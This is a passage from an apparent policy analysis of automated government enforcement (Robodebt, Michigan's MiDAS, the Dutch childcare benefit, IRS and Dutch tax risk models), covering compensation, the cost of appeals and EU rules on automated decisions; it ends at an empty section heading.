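Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand to Amato was invalid, because the decision-maker had no information that could have justified concluding that she owed money. The government formally ended the scheme in June 2020.

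Browne and Brumby-Rendell also credit the community groups, academics and affected people who had kept up pressure since 2017. This had led to an ombudsman's investigation and Senate inquiries, but none of them ended averaging. A summary of the 2023 Royal Commission report, circulated within the government by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023), lists the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal among the checks that did nothing to hinder the scheme.

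### Two settlements

Gordon Legal, a private law firm, had started a class action eight days before the Amato ruling. The case settled in 2021 for about $112 million, on top of the government's refunds. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a much more serious accusation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful.

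Two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement in 2024, and the government signed a new one in September 2025. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

Most people whose money the government took can accept $1,750 without proving anything further. Others can receive $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if the debt materially contributed to that death. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed payments by the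 end of July 2028.

About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of the 433,000, although the government had contacted eligible people by post, email, text message or online inbox. After the litigation funder's $35 million is deducted, the compensation works out at about $3,500 per registered person. Most of the people the scheme harmed did not come forward, even with a notice, a lawyer and money on offer.

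The Royal Commission also led to changes in appeals, and a new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one. Its president must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law and must tell ministers about systemic problems. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can decide important questions, and most tribunal members must take its decisions into account. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. Masterton's case shows how easily that can happen, so the duty to report systemic problems may matter more than the panel.

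### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its new computer system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically. MiDAS used fixed rules, and Engstrom calls it a crude algorithm, so its accusations were not AI findings.

Workers alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that when a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if no answer came within ten days. They also alleged that it spread quarterly pay evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, the same error Robodebt made over a longer period. Someone who earned $7,800 in six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would then appear to have hidden $600 in every week of unemployment.

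The rule on silence did even more damage. Fraud means making a false statement on purpose, and a missed questionnaire is not evidence of purpose. The agency sent the questionnaire to online accounts that many people no longer checked. The system also looked back six years, reaching claims from as early as 2007. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The state then seized wages and tax refunds. It later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

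Unemployed workers and the car workers' union sued in federal court in 2015, and the automatic findings ended that August. The agency then had to recheck them, and it found an error rate of 93% in cases that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The completed review reversed about 53,000 (85%) of the 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

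In an interim breakdown from the State of Michigan (2017), only 5% of these reversals rested on a finding that the agency had not overpaid the claimant at all. Many of the other claimants may have owed something because they or an employer had made an honest mistake. Only 0.5% of the reversals were cases that the state's hearing office had sent back, so the appeal system had contributed little. That count may leave out people who had already won outright, but hearings clearly had not exposed the scale of the problem.

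Compensation took much longer than the review. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, the state argued about deadlines and about whether citizens could claim money for a breach of Michigan's constitution. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that in most circumstances they could, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

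According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the settlement covered about 3,000 people. That is 6% of those accused. Only people whose assets the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, because the law gave them six months to act and the lawsuit began that September. Someone whose wages the state took in 2014 could get a refund, but nothing from this settlement for a lost car or a ruined credit record. People can meet such a short deadline only if they soon realise that the agency has wronged them, and most had no reason to suspect a faulty computer.

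### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch government pays much of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and the parents pay the rest. For over a decade, the Tax Administration made parents return the full benefit if they made a small error in the paperwork or could not prove that they had paid their entire share.

In another invented example, childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays 80% and the parent pays €2,000, but she can find receipts for only €1,800 of her share. If officials had accepted that she bought €9,800 of care, her benefit would have been €7,840 and she would have owed €160. Under the rule she owed the full €8,000, fifty times as much. For a family on a modest income, a few years of such demands could mean losing the house.

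From 2013 the Tax Administration used a learned model to score families' applications for risk, so its flags were AI findings in the strict sense. Until 2018 the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official checked the high-scoring applications without being told the reason for the score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million. Fraud teams also investigated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency together, so a parent could come under suspicion even if the model had not flagged her.

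Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but the repayment rule determined the consequences. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more fairly, but families would still have received bills for €8,000 over a missing €200.

Parents did appeal, but the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. A parent with her complete file and a good lawyer could still have lost. In Stewart's classification, these parents had evidence and a forum, but the problem was the standard the forum applied.

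Several people outside the appeal system identified the pattern. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from one childcare agency, saw the same treatment in one file after another. The national ombudsman criticised the investigation of these parents in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the Tax Administration, wrote that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, but her superiors set the advice aside. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained documents, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions when ministers gave incomplete answers.

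On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position, holding that the authorities could reclaim part of the benefit and had to consider whether the sum was proportionate. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### Paying the Dutch parents

The state promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The operation has a budget of €11.3 billion over several years, and about 60% of the recognised victims have received the minimum, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house.

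Parents who lost more can claim additional damages. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of compensation, told parliament on 3 July that more than 20,000 parents had done so by 1 June 2026 and that the government expects about 26,000. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to handle these claims, so the government has moved parents to faster routes with standard amounts and aims to finish by the end of 2027. The newest route had dealt with just over 500 parents in six months, and about 75 of them had signed a settlement. In June the Council of State concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive, so parents whose claims stall have lost one way to speed them up.

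The recovery operation has also reversed the burden of proof. Officials recognise a parent as a victim if, for instance, the Tax Administration stopped her benefit without an individual assessment, demanded far too many documents or failed to ask for the missing one. If the state cannot show that it wrote to her before stopping the benefit, that can count in her favour. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen rejected this as inaccurate and incomplete, because a record that the office posted a standard letter does not show whether or how the parent answered. She refused to reassess anyone, partly because it would frighten families who had already been through this.

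Nobody can say how many of these payments went to people whom the state had treated properly. Generous rules after a scandal will compensate some of them, just as a crude flag beforehand catches innocent people, but this mistake costs the treasury money and doesn't harm the family. Parents who want their exact losses calculated must still make a plausible case themselves for the amount and its cause.

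### Who broke the cases open

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | Annual pay spread over fortnights | Silence treated as fraud | Full repayment for small gaps |
| Learned model | No | No | Yes, to choose whom to check |
| Period | 2015 to 2019 | 2013 to 2015 | Over a decade, to 2019 |
| People | About 433,000 unlawful debts | 49,910 accused, most wrongly | Over 69,000 applied for redress |
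| Individual appeals | Often won, then ignored | Led to few corrections | Usually lost |
| What forced the change | Legal aid test case | Lawsuits, then a full review | Lawyer, press and MPs, then the court |
| Compensation | $112 million, then up to $475 million | $20.8 million refunded, $20 million settlement | €11.3 billion budgeted |

These cases weaken the argument for acting first more than any experiment on human reviewers does, because that argument relies on appeals to correct mistakes. It also relies on saving money. The Australian government expected its package of welfare measures, mostly Robodebt, to save $1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost it more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

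Delay alone would not have overturned the debts, as a defender of acting first can point out. Centrelink's internal reviewers often kept averaging income when someone complained, so a hearing before them would probably have confirmed the debt. The Dutch courts would have confirmed the debts there too. But waiting would have let people keep their wages and tax refunds while others argued about the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. This helps only people who dispute their debts, and formal internal reviews covered just 1.1% of Robodebts.

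Access to evidence worked well for the few who could use it. Amato's case depended on payslips and needed no statistician. But each successful challenge removed only one bad debt, and the government could end any awkward case by conceding. Rights to test a finding would have done more if the agency had also been required to publish the outcomes, as the new Australian tribunal must now do for important rulings. They would have done almost nothing for the Dutch parents, whose problem was how the law was interpreted.

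The Michigan review is the best evidence for making institutions look for their own errors. It reversed tens of thousands of findings that few of the accused had managed to overturn themselves, but it came at least two years late. Under the benchmarking that Engstrom and Ho propose, staff could have investigated 100 randomly chosen accusations in the first months. With an error rate of 85%, they would have found about 85 wrong, give or take seven. This would perhaps have taken a small team a few weeks.

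However, government lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands had explained what was wrong, in 2014 and 2017 respectively, and their superiors carried on, so ignorance was not the main problem. If an audit reports only to managers who need the savings, they could easily ignore it too, so its results have to go to somebody outside who can act on them.

We can't tell from the three scandals how often appeals fail to expose a faulty system, because these cases are famous for having gone so wrong. Engstrom fairly complains that critics keep returning to MiDAS when they should be studying a wider range of tools. Some agencies probably notice that they are losing a run of appeals and correct the fault without publicity. Other faulty systems may still be running because no journalist or lawyer has come across enough of their victims.

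That last step depends heavily on money. Public funding allowed Victoria Legal Aid to file a second case when the first threatened to collapse. Neither Masterton nor Amato could sensibly have hired a barrister over a debt of less than $4,000. The Royal Commission asked the government to take this kind of work into account when it next sets funding for legal aid and community law centres.

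## Can the accused afford an answer? Tax audits

Most people who dispute a government finding have no publicly funded test case like Amato's and must decide whether contesting it is worth the cost. Tax authorities deal with both cleaners and multinationals, sometimes in the same court, so tax audits show clearly how that cost affects each.

### When a challenge pays

A challenge is financially worthwhile if the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of the challenge. Suppose the tax office refuses a cleaner's $3,000 credit, and a lawyer who puts her chances at 80% would charge $3,000. A challenge would win her $2,400 on average, less than the lawyer's fee. Now suppose a company disputes a $30 million assessment, and its lawyers see a 30% chance of success and expect to spend $2 million. A challenge would save it $9 million on average, more than its legal costs.

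| | Cleaner | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | $3,000 | $30 million |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 30% |
| Expected gain | $2,400 | $9 million |
| Cost | $3,000 | $2 million |
| Average result of fighting | Loses $600 | Gains $7 million |

The cleaner is probably right, but financially she should give up, because even with evidence that guaranteed a win, she would only recover enough to cover the lawyer's bill. The company is probably wrong but should still fight, because doing so is worthwhile at any chance of winning above 7%.

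The rule leaves out some of what a credit claimant could lose. In the United States, the tax authority can bar someone from claiming the main credit for low-paid workers for two years if she claimed it recklessly, and for ten if she claimed it fraudulently. The rule also understates what a company could lose, because a company that loses can often expect the same dispute over later years.

### How the IRS chooses returns

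The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has scored tax returns by computer since around 1970. Its best-known tool, the Discriminant Function System, learned from the results of past audits to estimate how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Its flags are therefore AI findings in the strict sense. The IRS keeps the formula secret. Simpler methods reach many more people. If a return leaves out income that an employer or bank has reported, the IRS finds the gap by matching the data and sends a letter proposing more tax. It does not count this letter as an audit.

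The Earned Income Tax Credit can pay low-wage workers more than they owe in tax. Claims go through the Dependent Database, which mostly applies fixed rules to records about children and the adults they live with. Its flags are not generally AI findings, so low-income taxpayers who assume an AI picked them, as they may well do, would usually be wrong.

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Forty-three of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them the model produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

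An outsider can learn little from the list. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. GAO described 57 of the others in a supplement. Officials said contractors supplied AI tools for building criminal cases, but some of these were missing even from the internal list. The definition of AI also changed. Federal guidance told agencies to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024, so a simple learned model could drop off the list even if the IRS still used it to choose whom to audit.

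The IRS has a tool that analyses past cases from its own appeals office to improve future audits and appeals. This is a clear example of what Galanter called repeat play. The tool could help taxpayers if examiners drop weak cases earlier, but it could also help the IRS win more often against people who have never been through an appeal.

IRS policy requires staff to record a model's type, inputs, outputs and data before deploying it, and to update the record at least once a year. A revised policy of February 2026 brought back a review by tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers for uses the agency classes as high-impact. Under government-wide guidance, that class covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The IRS could argue that an audit score falls outside this class because an official chooses the audits.

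The IRS also has fewer people to apply these rules. Its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, and the research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Officials told GAO that one model for ranking returns might never be used because nobody would be left to carry out the audits. They also expected that fewer audits would leave less data for retraining models, which would lead to more audits of people who owe no additional tax.

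The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, is more optimistic. According to Money, he says new data and analytic strategies will find evasion the agency would have missed a few years ago.

### An audit by letter

The IRS usually audits Earned Income Tax Credit claims by mail. In its first letter, it gives the claimant 30 days to prove, for instance, that her child lived with her for more than half the year. She might send school records or a letter from her landlord. In most of these audits, the IRS has not yet paid the refund, and it holds back the part that comes from the credit until it decides.

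If she doesn't reply, or the examiner finds her papers insufficient, the IRS denies the credit and sends a formal notice. She then has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, which charges $60 and has a simplified procedure for disputes of up to $50,000 a year. Most people who petition have no lawyer. The taxpayer generally bears the burden of proof, so a missing school record counts against her.

The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, has studied these audits for two decades. In a survey it reported to Congress in 2007, more than a quarter of claimants had not understood that the IRS was auditing them. Its later data suggest that in roughly four in ten letter audits of people with incomes under $50,000, the taxpayer never replied. Research on renewing food and health benefits points to the same problem with relying on mail.

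When a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter, the IRS records a refused credit, just as it would if it had proved the claim false, so the audit looks like a success. A model trained on such results would partly learn to predict who does not answer letters.

The best evidence on how many of those refusals were wrong dates from 2004, when the National Taxpayer Advocate studied claimants who had lost the credit and later asked the IRS to reconsider. About 43% of them got money back, receiving on average 96% of what they had first claimed. People who ask for reconsideration probably have better cases than those who don't, so 43% is too high for the whole group. Still, many of the claimants studied had been entitled to nearly all the money from the start.

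The 2007 report also compared claimants with and without a representative. Only about 2% had one, and about 41% of them kept the full credit, against 23% of the rest. Stronger cases may attract representatives, so this gap too is probably an upper limit on the effect of representation. Even if representation accounted for the whole gap, raising the chance of keeping a $3,000 credit by about 18 percentage points would be worth about $540, and hardly any lawyer would take the case for that.

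The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists refund delays and confusing refusal notices among the most serious problems because they endanger people's right to a review. The accompanying press release, IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026), predicts a smooth year for most taxpayers but a harder one for those who run into problems.

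### An audit with experts

Meta's dispute with the IRS concerned a 2010 deal in which the company, then called Facebook, transferred rights to its technology and user base outside North America to an Irish subsidiary. A company must set the price of such a transfer, known as the transfer price, as if it were dealing with an unrelated buyer. A low price moves taxable profit abroad.

The dispute reached the Tax Court in 2016, and the court decided it in May 2025 as *Facebook v. Commissioner*. Facebook valued the rights at about $6.3 billion and the IRS at about $19.9 billion. Both sides called valuation experts, who disagreed about growth forecasts and the rate for converting future profits into present value. The judge accepted the IRS's general method, corrected its inputs, and arrived at about $7.8 billion.

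The IRS's figure was therefore about two and a half times the court's, and Facebook could afford to prove it was too high. It had told investors that losing could cost about $9 billion in tax, before interest and penalties. With that much at stake, even a $100 million defence would be worth the cost if it had slightly more than a 1% chance of success.

The two kinds of audit compare as follows.

| | Credit claimant, by letter | Large company |
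|---|---|---|
| Contact | Letters, usually with no assigned examiner | A team that works on the audit for years |
| Representation | About 2% in the 2007 report | Lawyers and accountants throughout |
| Response | Roughly four in ten do not reply | Lengthy negotiation over documents |
| Evidence | School records, a landlord's letter | Economists and valuation reports |
| Money meanwhile | The IRS holds the refund | Disputed tax stays unpaid until the Tax Court rules, with interest |

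The last row needs explaining because the law gives both targets the same right not to pay a disputed tax bill before the Tax Court rules. The claimant gets little from this because she is waiting for a refund. Large companies sometimes wait for refunds too, and refunds above a few million dollars need an extra review. Companies that lose also have to pay or give security if they want to hold off collection during an appeal. Coca-Cola lost a transfer-pricing case about the years 2007 to 2009, paid about $6 billion in tax and interest in 2024, and was able to continue its appeal.

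The IRS may be the weaker party against opponents like these. It hired an outside law firm for its audit of Microsoft under a contract worth about $2.2 million, and Congress later restricted that kind of help.

The cost rule also applies to the agency. If letter audits of a $3,000 credit cost the IRS a hypothetical $150 each, they pay for themselves when more than one in 20 ends in a refusal. Far more than that end in refusal because the taxpayer does not reply. An audit of a multinational may bring in billions, or the IRS may spend ten years on it and lose. In 2019 the IRS commissioner defended letter audits to Congress as the most efficient use of the agency's staff.

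### What the selection rule aims at

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), a Stanford-led team including Elzayn and Smith measured one effect of that choice. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, and it was not due simply to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often.

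The team then simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants at higher rates. Three other policies tended to raise Black claimants' audit rate: looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, limiting how many complicated returns are audited, and minimising the share of audits that find nothing. The third is surprising because it amounts to avoiding false positives. But an agency that only tries to avoid fruitless audits will favour small, simple errors that it can easily prove, and those errors are not spread evenly between Black and other claimants.

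These findings cover 2014 tax returns. In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency's early research supported the findings. That September he announced a substantial cut in letter audits of the credit and changes to how the IRS selected them. No comparable measurement for later years appears to be public, so people outside the agency can't tell how much of the gap remains.

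### The Dutch VAT model

The Dutch tax authority also uses a computer to choose which small businesses to check. Value added tax (VAT) lets a business reclaim the tax it paid on purchases, and a firm that paid more than it collected asks for a refund. *Signal model office test OB (OBN)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the model that screens these requests, known as OB Negatief. The authority receives about 2.6 million requests a year and can check only some by hand.

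Staff trained a statistical model on past data, including earlier manual checks, so its flags are AI findings. The model gives each refund request from a small or medium-sized business a score that combines the probability of an error with its possible size. Requests with high scores go to an official, as do returns that trigger a fixed rule. If the score multiplies the two parts, a €2,000 claim with a 40% chance of being entirely wrong counts for €800, and a €60,000 claim with a 5% chance counts for €3,000. This scoring is closer to the selection method that did better in the Stanford simulations than to one that considers only the probability of an error.

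Large companies have a separate scoring model, but they also talk with their tax inspectors. According to Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, Dutch decisions to audit also draw on a taxpayer's attitude and behaviour and on company interviews. A firm that meets its inspector can explain an odd figure before it raises suspicion.

One small company challenged the tax authority's use of a risk selection model, OB Negatief, to select it. VATupdate's *Court Upholds VAT Assessments and Lawfulness of Risk Selection Model* (2026) reports that the District Court of The Hague ruled this use lawful, with a sufficient legal basis and human oversight. The tax authority had argued that the model uses ordinary business data and only chooses cases for people to examine. The company also objected to a lack of transparency, discrimination, the way officials entered during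 a home visit, and an investigation that continued after the company was dissolved. The court rejected every objection and upheld the extra VAT for 2018 to 2022, with fines and interest.

The ruling follows from a distinction that Dutch courts had already drawn. In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that a correct assessment generally stands even if officials selected the return improperly, unless the selection breached a fundamental right, such as freedom from discrimination. Most small firms would therefore waste money by challenging the algorithm, and should instead pay a bookkeeper who can show that the purchases were real.

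The exception for discrimination is hard to use because the evidence lies with the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, which has barely looked for it. According to the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën), the Belastingdienst switched off OB Negatief and two other models on 20 January 2021 over doubts about privacy law, and decided a week later to switch them back on. In its 2025 reply to the data protection regulator, the Belastingdienst listed three concerns the regulator had raised: it might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective, it did not regularly investigate possible discrimination, and it could not always show that a person had made a meaningful decision after the computer's selection.

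The regulator demanded a plan for testing the tools by 1 December 2025 and received it on time (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). One obstacle was that a test for ethnic discrimination may need data on ethnicity, which the law strictly protects. The regulator accepts that the tax authority may use such data for these tests in exceptional cases, according to Monterie's *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (2026).

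Progress has been slow. On 11 November 2026 the regulator announced that the tax authority had failed 10 of 12 checks on data protection. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the authority still could not show meaningful human intervention alongside its algorithms and did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to put data protection in order everywhere. The tax authority had examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026), a *Trouw* headline.

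The conclusions of the Hague judges and the regulator may be compatible because they addressed different questions. The judges reviewed one company's audit, in which an inspector could point to the company's books. The regulator asked whether the authority could show the same across all its systems. The company's lawyers could not have answered that wider question for any fee the company was likely to pay.

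### Reading the tax file

A Hungarian company in the Glencore commodities group won a right that smaller taxpayers can also use. The Hungarian tax authority refused to let it deduct VAT because, the authority said, it knew or should have known that its suppliers were committing fraud. Much of the evidence came from separate proceedings against those suppliers, which Glencore had taken no part in. The authority treated the findings from those proceedings as binding, and Glencore saw only part of the material behind them.

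The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 (case C-189/18) that a tax authority may rely on findings from other proceedings only under certain conditions. It must tell the taxpayer what evidence it is using, including evidence from those proceedings. On request, it must let the taxpayer see the documents it intends to rely on and any that might help the defence, unless a public interest such as someone else's privacy justifies a restriction. A court must be able to check whether the authority obtained and used the evidence lawfully. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning would also apply to an automated flag that one agency passes to another.

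The same company had already won a different case, about timing, in 2017. According to TaxLive's *Glencore Agriculture Hungary*, the court held that EU law does not allow the deadline for a VAT refund to be extended during a tax investigation. The Hungarian rule at issue let the authority hold a refund until its investigators had reported, even when the taxpayer was not entirely to blame for the delay. An American claimant whose credit the IRS holds during a slow letter audit would welcome the same principle.

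Much of the law that small companies rely on comes from cases fought by big ones, because only they have enough at stake to pay for litigation. But big companies choose disputes that matter to them, and a small firm still has to know that it may ask for the file and what to look for in it. The value of that right also depends on how thoroughly officials search. On 30 September 2026 the Dutch Council of State ruled in a case involving two citizens who wanted to know whether they had been on the tax authority's blacklists. According to Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026), the minister must decide again, partly because his officials had not searched a closed-off data vault and other restricted systems.

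### Who could pay for the answer

American law lets a taxpayer who beats the IRS recover reasonable costs, but the conditions exclude most disputes. The taxpayer must substantially win, must have used the IRS's internal procedures first, and must have a net worth of no more than $2 million (for a business, no more than $7 million and 500 employees). Most importantly, the IRS pays nothing if its position was "substantially justified", meaning reasonable even though wrong. If a claimant produces her school records only in court, the IRS can argue that it reasonably refused the credit based on the papers it had.

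For the hypothetical cleaner, hiring the lawyer would be financially worthwhile only if she recovered his whole bill in more than a quarter of the cases she won. The law also ordinarily caps the hourly rate she can recover, at about $250 in 2025, and gives nothing for her own time. A formal settlement offer can help, because a taxpayer who then gets a court result at least as good as the offer may recover costs incurred after it, even if the IRS was reasonable. This rule mainly helps taxpayers who already have a lawyer to tell them about it.

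More generous repayment of costs leads to more challenges. The Netherlands pays winning objectors a standard sum for each step of a dispute, whatever they spent. Firms began to challenge property valuations and car taxes for thousands of owners at no charge, earning their income from these payments. Parliament cut the payments in such cases to a quarter from 2024. Some of the firms were probably filing objections in bulk for the money, but they also made small disputes worth pursuing, which the American rule hardly ever does.

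The federal government helps fund about 130 Low Income Taxpayer Clinics, which represent people with modest incomes against the IRS for free or a token fee. They take on roughly 20,000 clients a year with $20 million to $30 million in federal funding, so each client costs the government perhaps $1,000 to $1,500, leaving aside the clinics' other work and income. That is more than the $540 that a representative seemed to add to a single $3,000 claim. The comparison understates the clinics' value, because a client may also avoid a ban and get the credit in later years, and a lawyer who sees 50 similar refusals can spot a faulty rule. But the IRS audited more than 300,000 returns with this credit in a typical year of the 2010s, and the clinics could have represented fewer than a tenth of those people.

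Neutral experts would suit some disputes better than others. In *Facebook*, a court-appointed economist might have helped the judge choose between two valuations $13 billion apart, but each side would still have hired its own. An economist would not help a cleaner whose dispute is about where a child slept. An independent expert would help her most by examining the system that selects people for audit. If that examination cost $100,000 and covered 300,000 audits, it would cost about 33 cents per audit.

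Free AI assistants are the newest and cheapest remedy. They can explain a letter in plain language, list the documents the IRS accepts, and draft a reply. If answering takes the cleaner an evening that she values at $100, the challenge is worth her time if it has more than about a 3% chance of success.

There is little direct evidence on the quality of this help. In TaxCalcBench, a test published in mid-2025 by the software company Column Tax, the best model correctly completed fewer than a third of simplified federal returns. Some of the mistakes concerned eligibility for credits, which is what a letter audit is about. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. Filling in a whole return is also harder than explaining one letter.

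By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred court decisions about filings that contained cases or quotations invented by AI. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers. A false citation does little harm in a letter to a tax examiner, who wants a landlord's statement rather than case law, but a false fact is much more dangerous. If an AI assistant writes that a child lived with the claimant all year when it was only eight months, and the claimant signs the letter, a correct claim can look fraudulent and lead to a ten-year ban.

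A better tool for claimants would cite its sources, as the assistant in the California study of default judgments did for each recommendation. It could cite a document the claimant has photographed for every sentence of the draft, and leave a gap where she has none.

GAO found that the IRS's voice and chat assistants handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before, and that the agency is developing or using AI to simplify its notices. These session counts do not measure how many answers were right. If the IRS ran an assistant that helped people dispute its decisions, the assistant would need some protection from managers with revenue to collect, so the clinics would be better placed to run it.

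The IRS could measure the benefit cheaply by printing a link to a clinic's assistant on a random half of its audit letters, then comparing how many people in each half replied and how many kept the credit. The benefit might be small, since the assistant can only help people who open the envelope. If four in ten still did not reply, the IRS would learn more by phoning a few hundred of them than by improving the software.

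## Minimum procedural safeguards

Most protections in tax, benefits and public contracting work only for people who respond, so phoning taxpayers who ignore an audit letter would help. The table compares small enforcement targets with large ones. No benefit claimant is a large target, so the table compares claimants with a company that the European Commission accuses of breaking competition law.

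| Target | Records | Expert help | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended borrower | A notice, and the file if she asks | Costs more than a new loan is worth to her | Bar first, reply later |
| Large contractor | Its lawyers demand the file | Routine expense | Bar first, often negotiable |
| Benefit claimant | Usually after the decision | Unaffordable for small sums | Payment may stop first |
| Company in a competition case | The file, before the decision | Economists in a data room | No fine until the decision |
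| Tax credit claimant | Must find her own | Costs more than it recovers | Refund held during the audit |
| Multinational in a tax dispute | Negotiated over years | Valuation experts | Disputed tax unpaid until the ruling |

In contracting and tax, the written rules are nearly the same for large and small targets, but large ones can ask questions, pay for help and wait for a result. Minimum safeguards therefore have to work for someone who has no lawyer and may never reply.

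### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data matches and fixed rules as well as learned models. But it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can try to avoid it by having an official sign each decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. By the Court's reasoning, a fraud score could also count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it. An agency could defend itself with evidence that its officials often don't follow the score, such as the New Zealand injury insurer's figure that half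 of its flagged claims ended with no change.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the assessor had actually used her data. Giving her a formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. Such an explanation resembles Stewart's proposed right to rerun a decision. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

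The GDPR allows national law to authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and lets governments restrict people's rights for purposes such as tax, social security and preventing crime. Someone flagged for benefit fraud may therefore have less protection than someone refused a phone contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects a person. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Tax audits and bars on public contracts are not on the list. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act, so Article 86 would not have helped the victims of Robodebt or MiDAS.

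It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and most of the remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems was postponed, so a claimant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell people that such a system is being used on them was also postponed.

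### What Britain, the United States and Australia require

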